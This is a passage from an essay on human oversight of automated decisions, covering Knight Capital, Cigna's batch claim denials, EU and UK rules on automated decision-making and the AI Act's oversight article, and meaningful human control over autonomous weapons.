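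Henrichs and colleagues attribute many of these events to brief shortages of liquidity. When traders cancel their standing offers to buy or sell, gaps open between the available prices, and a single order can push the price across a gap. People can also cancel offers and place large orders, so a very fast price movement need not come from fast machines competing with each other. They do not rule out other mechanisms, and they lacked the full record of orders that could settle the question. Whatever the cause, nobody can intervene during an event that lasts less than 1.5 seconds. It is less clear how much harm these events do, because a seller's loss at the bottom of a crash is usually a buyer's gain.

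### Knight Capital

A loss that built up over 45 minutes nearly destroyed the American broker Knight Capital on August 1, 2012, and senior staff saw it growing from the start. The case is closer to Wiener's comparison with ataxia than the Flash Crash is. The facts come from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

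Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. Days before the loss, a technician installing new software missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a marker on certain new orders switched it on. A counter had once stopped the old code when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code. The server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received, turning 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, or more than $10 million a minute.

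The first signs came well before the loss. From 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that named the old code in an error message. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read messages of that kind.

After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large and growing position in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these trades were coming from. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

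Knight could have disconnected the router from the market, but it had given its staff no clear guidance on when to do so. The system could act, but it lacked what Wiener called feedback. Nobody could have checked 1,500 trades a second, but comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have revealed the fault. The SEC criticised Knight for having no such control. Speed made the mistake very expensive, but Knight had ample time to prevent it. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

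### Too many decisions to review

Suppose an organisation's software makes 6,000 decisions an hour, and a proper review of one decision takes three minutes. One reviewer can complete 20 reviews an hour, so 20 reviewers can complete 400, or about 7 percent of the total. Reviewing every decision properly would take 300 reviewers. If the organisation requires the 20 reviewers to sign off all 6,000 decisions, they will have 12 seconds for each one.

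| Time per review | Reviews per hour by 20 people | Share of 6,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 400 | 7% |
| 1 minute | 1,200 | 20% |
| 30 seconds | 2,400 | 40% |
| 12 seconds | 6,000 | 100% |

The bottom row would look best in an annual report because a person has signed off on every decision, but that person may not have been able to notice an error.

Suppose software makes 6,000 decisions an hour, 2 percent of them wrong, and reviewers can check 400 an hour. A random sample of 400 would contain about eight of the 120 errors, and the other 112 would go through even if the reviewers never missed anything. The reviewers could catch more if the organisation sent them the cases most likely to be wrong. If those 400 cases included half the errors, they could catch up to 60, but this depends on the software, or whoever sets the selection rule, being able to predict where errors are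 likely. Holding every decision until someone has reviewed it would create a backlog of 5,600 cases an hour. After one eight-hour day, the same reviewers would need another 14 working days to clear it, even if no new cases arrived.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PXDX compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. When they did not match, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about 10 seconds.

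At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At three minutes each, they would take 15,000 hours, or the full-time work of roughly 45 doctors for the two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Spending three minutes on each would have taken her more than 6,000 hours, but those two months have only 1,416 hours in total.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the figures. According to The Hospitalist, two members of Cigna health plans sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that it had failed to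 give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

The figures do not show how many of the denials were wrong. In one case, a Cigna doctor wrongly signed off on refusing a $350 blood test claim from Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor. The test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

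AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, can cause the same shortage of review time in skilled work. In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, announced that hundreds of its agents had spent close to a week building a web browser and had written more than a million lines of code. A person carefully reading 500 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, to review a million lines. Programmers who downloaded the code soon after the announcement reported that it would not compile, meaning it could not be turned into a working program. An automated check could have found that fault in minutes, and nobody depended on the browser. Subtler faults, such as a security hole in code that otherwise runs well, are harder to find automatically, so people would have to read the code to find them.

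### Whether the speed is necessary

People decide how fast most of these systems run, and many of the systems' decisions have no real deadline. This objection applies almost completely to the Cigna case. The patients had already had their tests, so another week of review would have delayed only a payment. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create PXDX, cited cost, telling ProPublica that manual review of each denial would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors.

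Cigna's own estimates for one procedure show how much its savings depended on skipping the review. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. If that is right, proper reviews would have cost more than they saved. For this reason, Cigna had paid many small claims without review before it had the list. When a review costs too much, an insurer can still choose to pay the claim and bear the cost of a possible mistake itself, or deny it and leave that cost to the patient.

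The objection also applies to much of the work that AI agents produce, because it isn't urgent. A new browser, for example, wasn't needed within a week. Reviewers can sometimes reduce the amount of work they receive. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, announced in January 2026 that the project would stop paying rewards for reports of security flaws. AI-written reports had been wearing out its small security team, and fewer than one in twenty of the reports it received in 2025 described a real flaw. Ending the rewards reduced the incentive to send such reports, although it may also discourage some honest researchers.

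Speed is harder to give up where rivals compete on it. Johnson and colleagues mention a new transatlantic cable intended to save traders 5 milliseconds. A firm that waited for a person to approve each trade would lose most trades to firms that did not wait, and armed forces that fear a faster enemy are under similar pressure. A rule that binds everyone can remove some of this pressure. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that exchanges match orders in batches, for example every tenth of a second, so that being a millisecond faster would rarely matter. This would reduce the incentive to race, but a tenth of a second is still much too short for a person to review each decision. Knight, however, faced no competitive pressure to stay connected while its router was buying shares nobody had ordered.

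In other cases the deadline is physical, though people may still be able to extend it. A car travelling at 40 mph reaches a pedestrian 60 metres ahead in about 3.4 seconds. At 25 mph, the limit Uber set when it resumed testing, it takes about 5.4 seconds, and the car also needs less distance to stop. The lower speed adds about two seconds, which equals the shorter estimate of the whole window an attentive driver would have had in Tempe. A C-RAM crew has much less ability to extend its deadline, because the attacker decides when to fire and how fast the rocket flies.

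## The legal answer: human involvement that can change a decision

Decisions about loans, jobs and benefits rarely have a physical deadline like the C-RAM crew's, so lawmakers can require a person to take part in them. France did so in 1978, and its rule shaped later European law.

### From French law to a European directive

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a plan, code-named SAFARI, to link the French government's files on individuals through a single identification number. The outcry led to the data protection law of January 6, 1978. Its second article covered decisions that involve an assessment of human behaviour. A court could not base such a decision on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Public authorities and private firms could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The third article gave people a right to know and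 challenge the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

The rule for courts resembles Weizenbaum's view that a computer should not pass sentence, however much information it has. Outside the courts, a person had to contribute something to the decision, but the law set no minimum contribution.

The European Commission took up the idea when it proposed a data protection directive in 1990. It wanted people to keep some influence over important decisions about them, which they would lose if institutions judged them by their "data shadow" alone. In the explanatory notes to its amended proposal of 1992, the Commission also warned that a machine's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Psychologists began to call this tendency automation bias a few years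 later.

Article 15 of the 1995 directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The right covered decisions with legal or other significant effects, where the processing was meant to evaluate things such as a person's work performance, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

This wording addresses the 1990 concern better than the 1992 one. The Commission had described an official who accepts every result without thinking, yet an organisation could cite that official's signature as proof that the decision was not solely automated. Regulators and courts have tried to close this gap for much of the time since.

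### Article 22 and the token gesture

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 keeps the word "solely". People have a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

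The article makes exceptions when automating a decision is necessary for a contract between the organisation and the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the automation, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

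Article 22 does not cover a decision if a person takes a real part in it beforehand. A person who steps in afterwards is a safeguard for a decision the software has already made. Organisations that want to avoid the article therefore have an incentive to add a person for show.

In guidelines completed in 2018, Europe's data protection regulators warned organisations against fabricating human involvement. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) summarised the test in 2019. Reviewers must not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation. Their involvement must be more than a token gesture, and they need the "authority and competence" to go against the recommendation. They must also weigh and interpret it, which requires looking at more than the score.

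In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber, which had run the Tempe test car. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and it argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that the staff's role had been much more than symbolic.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, summarized a later, larger case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026). After complaints from 171 French drivers, the Dutch regulator investigated events between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while locked out.

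The fine came to almost 2 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover for 2025, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's commentary, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Biçer (2026) reported in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* that Uber called the fine "disproportionate" and said people now take part in such decisions. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The fine shows that a regulator will punish a company for leaving people out of such decisions. The 2023 judgment is more relevant to hurried reviewers, because in that case people had supposedly checked Uber's decisions.

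### When a score counts as a decision

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) on December 7, 2023.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan by comparing that person with groups of people who have similar characteristics and known payment records. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, which it regarded as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The regulator in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA,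 so she sued, and an administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

On SCHUFA's view, Article 22 would hardly have applied to anyone. The agency had automated its calculation but supposedly made no decision, and the bank that did make the decision could say that one of its employees was involved.

The Court rejected this and read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant. The Court added that, on SCHUFA's reading, the bank would have to explain automated logic it did not know to the applicant, while the agency that knew the logic would not have to. The Court therefore held that an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly"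 in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

This comes close to the Commission's concern of 1992, because the test is now how much the score influences the decision, whoever signs the letter. But it is hard to measure whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score. Suppose that of every 100 applicants a score would turn down, 95 should be turned down. A perfect reviewer would agree with the score 95 times, and so would a reviewer who disagreed only on five files picked at random. The rate of agreement alone cannot distinguish them, so a court also needs to know what the reviewers read and why they sometimes disagreed.

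In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025, the Court considered what the person affected by an automated decision may learn about it. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet resisted explaining the assessment, citing trade secrets.

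The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this duty, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome, for example that she would have passed if she had had no unpaid bill from the previous year. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases.

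The Court connected this right to the right to contest a decision. Someone who doesn't know they were refused because of an old unpaid bill cannot point out that the bill belonged to a neighbour. A good explanation also helps the employee who reviews the objection, who needs the same information. But the explanation comes after the refusal and benefits only people who ask for it.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

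The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates the system as well as the decision. Its strictest requirements, short of a ban, apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, the provider that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds them into the system where technically feasible, or identifies measures for the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) to carry out.

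The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable the people in charge of oversight to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- **Understand and monitor.** They must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and watch for anomalies and malfunctions. A loan officer might need to know that a credit model performs poorly for self-employed applicants.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** The Act mentions the bias by name and singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision.
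- **Interpret the output correctly.** An officer has to know, for example, whether a score of 40 means a 40 percent chance of default or a place in a ranking.
- **Decide against the system.** They must be able not to use it in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- **Intervene or stop it.** A stop button or similar procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

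The duty on automation bias requires awareness of the bias, which is easier to provide than the ability to resist it. An on-screen warning may make reviewers aware without changing what they do. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, find it odd that the Act singles out this bias when exhaustion, poor motivation and other biases also weaken oversight. They also note that the list mentions the system's output but not its input. A reviewer who fully understands a score may still miss that the software calculated it from the wrong person's income.

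The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These exceptions could cover many of the most consequential uses.

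If each reviewer misses one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. But two people who look at the same pair of photographs may well be fooled by the same resemblance, so the real figure is probably between one in ten and one in a hundred. The EDPS describes two ways to organise such a check. The second person can review the first person's decision, which suits cases with time for reflection, or each can judge without knowing the other's answer, which keeps the first opinion from influencing the second. Article 14 requires separate verification but does not expressly require hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second.

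Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider can supply a good override button, but the deployer decides who operates it and how many cases they receive.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, and to those built into products from August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation. The stand-alone group includes systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National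 Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The amendment also softened a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

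### Recent changes in Brussels, Britain and Arizona

The amendment to the AI Act was part of a larger package that the Commission published on November 19, 2025, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. In the same package, the Commission proposed to change Article 22 of the GDPR by replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The three existing exceptions would become those conditions. A company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. This would help lenders, who may struggle to show that automation is necessary because they can almost always employ a loan officer.

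The July 2026 regulation did not change Article 22. In November 2026, Mills & Reeve still described the article as a right with three exceptions.

Britain has already replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect on February 5, 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

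The new law also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Data Protection Act uses the same test for the police, in a section headed *Automated processing and significant decisions* (2018). That section could apply to a tool like Durham's if officers merely adopted its ratings and the result was significant enough.

The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026) explains what makes human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM) meaningful. Reviewers should assess the decision while they can still affect it. They need the ability to influence the outcome and the discretion and authority to change it. They should be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and they should take the relevant data into account. These requirements apply to every decision, so occasional spot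 checks are not enough. Designing the system does not count as meaningful involvement either, because it happens before any particular person's case arises.

The regulator also examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most employers believed that the software only supported their decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes evidence that often suggested it did more than that. In one case study, the software marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review all the scores, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones, who were the most likely to need a second look, before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the same manager's choices among the green candidates may involve real human judgment.

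The guidance was a consultation draft. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the consultation closed on May 29, 2026, final guidance was due that summer, and a statutory code of practice was not expected to take effect until 2027. The code will carry more weight than the guidance because courts must take it into account. The Information Commission is now responsible for this work, having taken over the ICO's functions on September 30, 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

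Arizona adopted a narrower rule for health insurance. Its House Bill 2175, signed in May 2025 and in force since July 1, 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review any denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. Signing denials in batches without opening the files, a practice former Cigna employees described, would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. It is less clear whether a director who opened each file for ten seconds would comply, because the Act sets no minimum time.

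### What a reviewer needs

These laws use overlapping words, such as authority, competence, meaningful and effective, without explaining how they fit together. Sterz and colleagues propose a definition. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be the reduction of risk, and argue that a person can do this effectively only under four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work, or a report that nobody reads, gives only the appearance of power.
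- **Access to information:** the person knows enough about the risk, the system and the possible interventions to choose the right one. The paper calls this "epistemic access". It does not require perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other interests.

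Oversight can be more or less effective, and how much of each condition a person needs depends on the context. The Uber driver in Tempe had causal power, since the brakes and steering worked. She could have got the information by looking up. The design of the job made self-control difficult because she had to stay alert in a car that usually drove itself, but this does not excuse her watching a television show.

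Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions are also conditions for moral responsibility. In their account, someone who lacks the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent a harm isn't morally responsible for failing to prevent it. An organisation that puts a person in this position can't fairly pass the blame to them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds research on job design to the four conditions, and suggests that more motivating and satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely.

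The EDPS, in its September 2025 report, calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's active involvement is more than a formality and improves the quality of the decisions. It calls oversight "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. Sterz and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms.

An organisation cannsatisfy a definition based on results with a job description, but nobody can apply such a definition to a single case in advance. A careful reviewer who correctly leaves a decision unchanged has not improved it, though the review was worth doing. The four conditions are easier to check beforehand, but a person could meet them reasonably well and still make mistakes. An organisation would need both, so that it could use the conditions to set up the job and the results to check whether the arrangement works.

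The EDPS also adopts the four conditions but replaces Sterz and colleagues' self-control with agency, meaning that operators must be able to override a decision when appropriate. Agency overlaps with causal power, and the change leaves attention and tiredness out of the list, although the EDPS discusses both elsewhere.

Its examples show how an employer can undermine the conditions. Advisers in the Polish employment offices could formally override the algorithm's categories, but they lacked information and real power. They had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme had the wrong aim because their targets rewarded issuing more debt notices over issuing accurate ones.

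### A loan refusal in 45 seconds

Suppose a nurse applies for a €12,000 loan. The bank's software recommends refusal and gives "irregular income" as the main reason. Her payslips show that she took three months of unpaid leave to care for her father and has been back on full pay for a year. Under the bank's rules, she should get the loan.

The bank allows a loan officer 45 seconds to review the file, but a proper review takes about six minutes: one to read the recommendation, three to check the payslips and bank statements, and two to compare them with the lending rules and decide.

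| Condition | Six minutes | 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The officer can approve the loan with one click | The same click still works |
| Access to information | The officer finds the leave and the return to full pay | The officer sees only the score and "irregular income" |
| Self-control | The officer is attentive | The officer is attentive at first, but may tire as the files mount up |
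| Fitting intentions | The officer wants the right answer | The officer still does, unless the bank rewards speed |

The time limit breaks access to information first. The officer keeps the power to approve the loan but has no reason to use it.

The design of the bank's form can also deprive an officer of causal power. If accepting a refusal takes one click but overriding it takes a four-minute written explanation, an officer with a strict 45-second limit cannot override anything. If the officer may run over time but a manager will object, the officer has causal power but is discouraged from using it. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat to these two conditions.

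A full day of such work can damage the other two. An officer who spends 45 seconds on each file would get through 640 in eight hours, compared with 80 at six minutes each, and exhaustion weakens self-control. The EDPS adds that time limits and targets for cost and profit shape what operators are trying to achieve. An officer whose bonus depends on finishing 640 files may stop looking for mistakes, because correcting them takes time.

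Under the GDPR, the nurse could argue that the officer never considered the relevant data, so the refusal was solely automated. If an outside agency supplied the score and the bank drew strongly on it, she could also rely on *SCHUFA*. From December 2027 the bank's software would have to meet Article 14. It could do so with a clear screen, a working override and a manual that explains automation bias, even if the bank still allowed the officer only 45 seconds.

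### What the laws leave out about time and workload

Legislators have listed what reviewers must be able to do, but Article 22, Article 14 and the British and Arizona rules set no minimum review time or maximum caseload. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue that the AI Act presumes people have almost superhuman capacities, since it expects them to monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop a system. They warn that oversight risks becoming an empty shell, especially when people supervise systems they do not fully understand or control.

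The British guidance rejects spot checks and calls for a real review of each decision. A company with 6,000 decisions an hour and 20 reviewers can't comply just by having its reviewers concentrate harder. It must hire many more people, acknowledge that its decisions are automated and accept the safeguards that apply, or make fewer decisions. The guidance implies this choice but gives no figure for when a company must make it.

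The best reply is that no single minimum review time would suit every decision. The EDPS gives the example of a photograph of a driver. Checking that it shows a person driving takes a moment, but judging whether it shows an offence takes longer. A fixed minimum could waste time on easy cases, and companies might treat it as all they need to give the difficult ones. General standards can also imply a time requirement. If reviewers must consider the relevant data and reading it takes four minutes, a 45-second limit breaks the rule. The British regulator did not need to time reviews to conclude that a manager who only glanced at red candidates was rubber-stamping their rejections. The EDPS tells organisations to provide "appropriate and sufficient time for review".

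This reply is a convincing argument against setting one review time for all decisions, but it does not justify leaving time out of the law. The applicant usually cannot see how long the officer spent on her file, and a regulator may not find out until thousands of people have been refused. Lawmakers could require each organisation to test how long a proper review takes, staff the work accordingly and keep records that an inspector can compare with the test results. Companies that log when a reviewer opens and closes a file already have much of the necessary data.

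Where the work is uniform enough, lawmakers can go further and limit how much one person may do. After newspaper reports in 1987 that overworked American laboratories were missing cancers in cervical smears, Congress ordered workload limits. Federal rules now allow one person to examine by eye no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which leaves an average of nearly five minutes per slide. This is a maximum, not a target, and laboratories must set lower limits for individual staff based on their performance.

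## Meaningful human control over weapons

The EU's rules on automated decisions do not cover warfare. The AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and the GDPR does not apply to national security. Campaigners and diplomats developed a separate standard for weapons, meaningful human control, under which people must retain real control over the use of force. Unlike a loan refusal, a missile strike cannot be reversed afterwards, so people must be able to exercise that control before or during the attack.

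### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are legal. In March 2013 a British minister had promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Defence Ministry doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports possible targets to one that fires on the evidence of its own sensors. The ministry thought such an attack would be legal if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly.

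The promise and the doctrine note were compatible because "human control" was vague. Article 36 pointed out that a person always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so promising human control rules out almost nothing. The group added "meaningful" and spelled out what people must contribute to each attack. The operator and the planners need enough information about the target area, the aim of the mission, the weapon's likely effects and the reason the system suggested a particular object. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

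Article 36 insisted on control over *individual attacks* because the laws of war forbid a commander to launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Nobody can state in general when the harm is excessive, and the group argued that this is a moral judgment the law leaves to people. It therefore rejected the ministry's view that proportionality was a hard problem artificial intelligence might one day solve. Weizenbaum had objected to automated judges on similar grounds.

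The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly, but often without the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted this omission, which meant the phrase could also refer to control over weapon systems in general or over certain of their functions. An army could control a drone in this broader sense by testing it thoroughly, training its crews and keeping an off switch, while nobody considered any of the attacks it made.

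### The American and Red Cross positions

The US Defense Department adopted its own formula a few months before Article 36 published its paper. Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The design of such weapons must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force (US Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09*, 2023). The department must test them under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use.

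The directive does not require a person to approve each target. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for failing to clear up the ambiguities of the first version, and the Arms Control Association noted that it again left "appropriate levels" unexplained. The United States had defended the word "appropriate" in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. That argument is reasonable, because a gun that shoots down rockets and a missile aimed at a house hardly need the same procedure, but the word does little to help an officer decide whether a particular arrangement falls short.

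"Judgment" also differs from "control". A commander can exercise judgment by deciding in the morning to send out a weapon that chooses its own targets in the afternoon. Article 36 would count that as control only if the commander knew enough about the afternoon's attacks to assess them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, bases its position on autonomous weapons on their effects. The user of such a weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and those that target people. It would allow others with limits on their targets, on the area and duration of their use, and on the presence of civilians, provided a person could step in or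 switch them off. These recommendations could allow a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles, but not a drone that hunts for soldiers by itself, because it targets people, however well it performs.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, set out to explain what control means when many devices and people stand between a decision and its effects. Their 2018 paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, builds on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, as Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, summarise it, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these into two conditions for control:

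- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons, above all the moral reasons for and against what it is doing. "System" here includes the people and procedures around the machine.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. It is enough if the person is in a position to understand these things.

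A sensor-fused shell, for example, flies to an area that a commander has chosen, searches for anything that matches a stored profile, such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and strikes the first match. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) points out that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match the profile.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a column of tanks in a valley with a shell that detects only heat. A school bus on the road would be a strong reason not to fire, but the shell cannot respond to that reason. The commander, however, has watched the valley, knows that her troops have closed the only road, and has chosen a shell that searches a few hundred metres for less than a minute. If a bus had been there, she would have seen it and held fire, so the arrangement as a whole tracks the reason even though the shell does not.

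Suppose an armed drone with a sensor that detects vehicles searches 200 square kilometres for three hours. A bus could enter the area in the second hour without anyone knowing. Requiring an operator to approve each strike may not help if the screen shows only "vehicle, 91 percent" and the operator has five seconds to decide.

| Arrangement | Would a school bus change the outcome? | Who understands the weapon and their responsibility for it? |
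|---|---|---|
| Shell fired into a small valley under observation | Yes, the commander would hold fire | The commander |
| Drone searching a large area for three hours | No | Perhaps the commander, though she cannot foresee its targets |
| The same drone, with five seconds to approve each strike | Probably not, since the operator would approve the bus too | Not the operator, unless someone has explained what the score means |

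On this account, the operator who presses the button may lack control even though the strike could not happen without that press. The operator would have pressed it whether the vehicle was a tank or a bus, so the relevant reason made no difference. The commander in the valley touched nothing after launch, but her earlier choices determined what the shell could hit. Similarly, under Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a driver too drunk to steer properly is still responsible for a crash because he was in control when he decided to drink before driving.

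The account is looser than Article 36's about who exercises control and when, but stricter about the arrangement as a whole, since a positive action and a signature do little to establish control if the action would have been the same whatever the facts. However, an army that meant to kill civilians could build weapons that responded perfectly to its reasons. The account therefore depends on which reasons count as relevant, and enemies at war are unlikely to agree on that. It also sets no threshold for how many reasons a system must track. The "in a position to understand" condition could become easy to meet, if a manufacturer can do so by supplying a long manual.

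### The Vincennes

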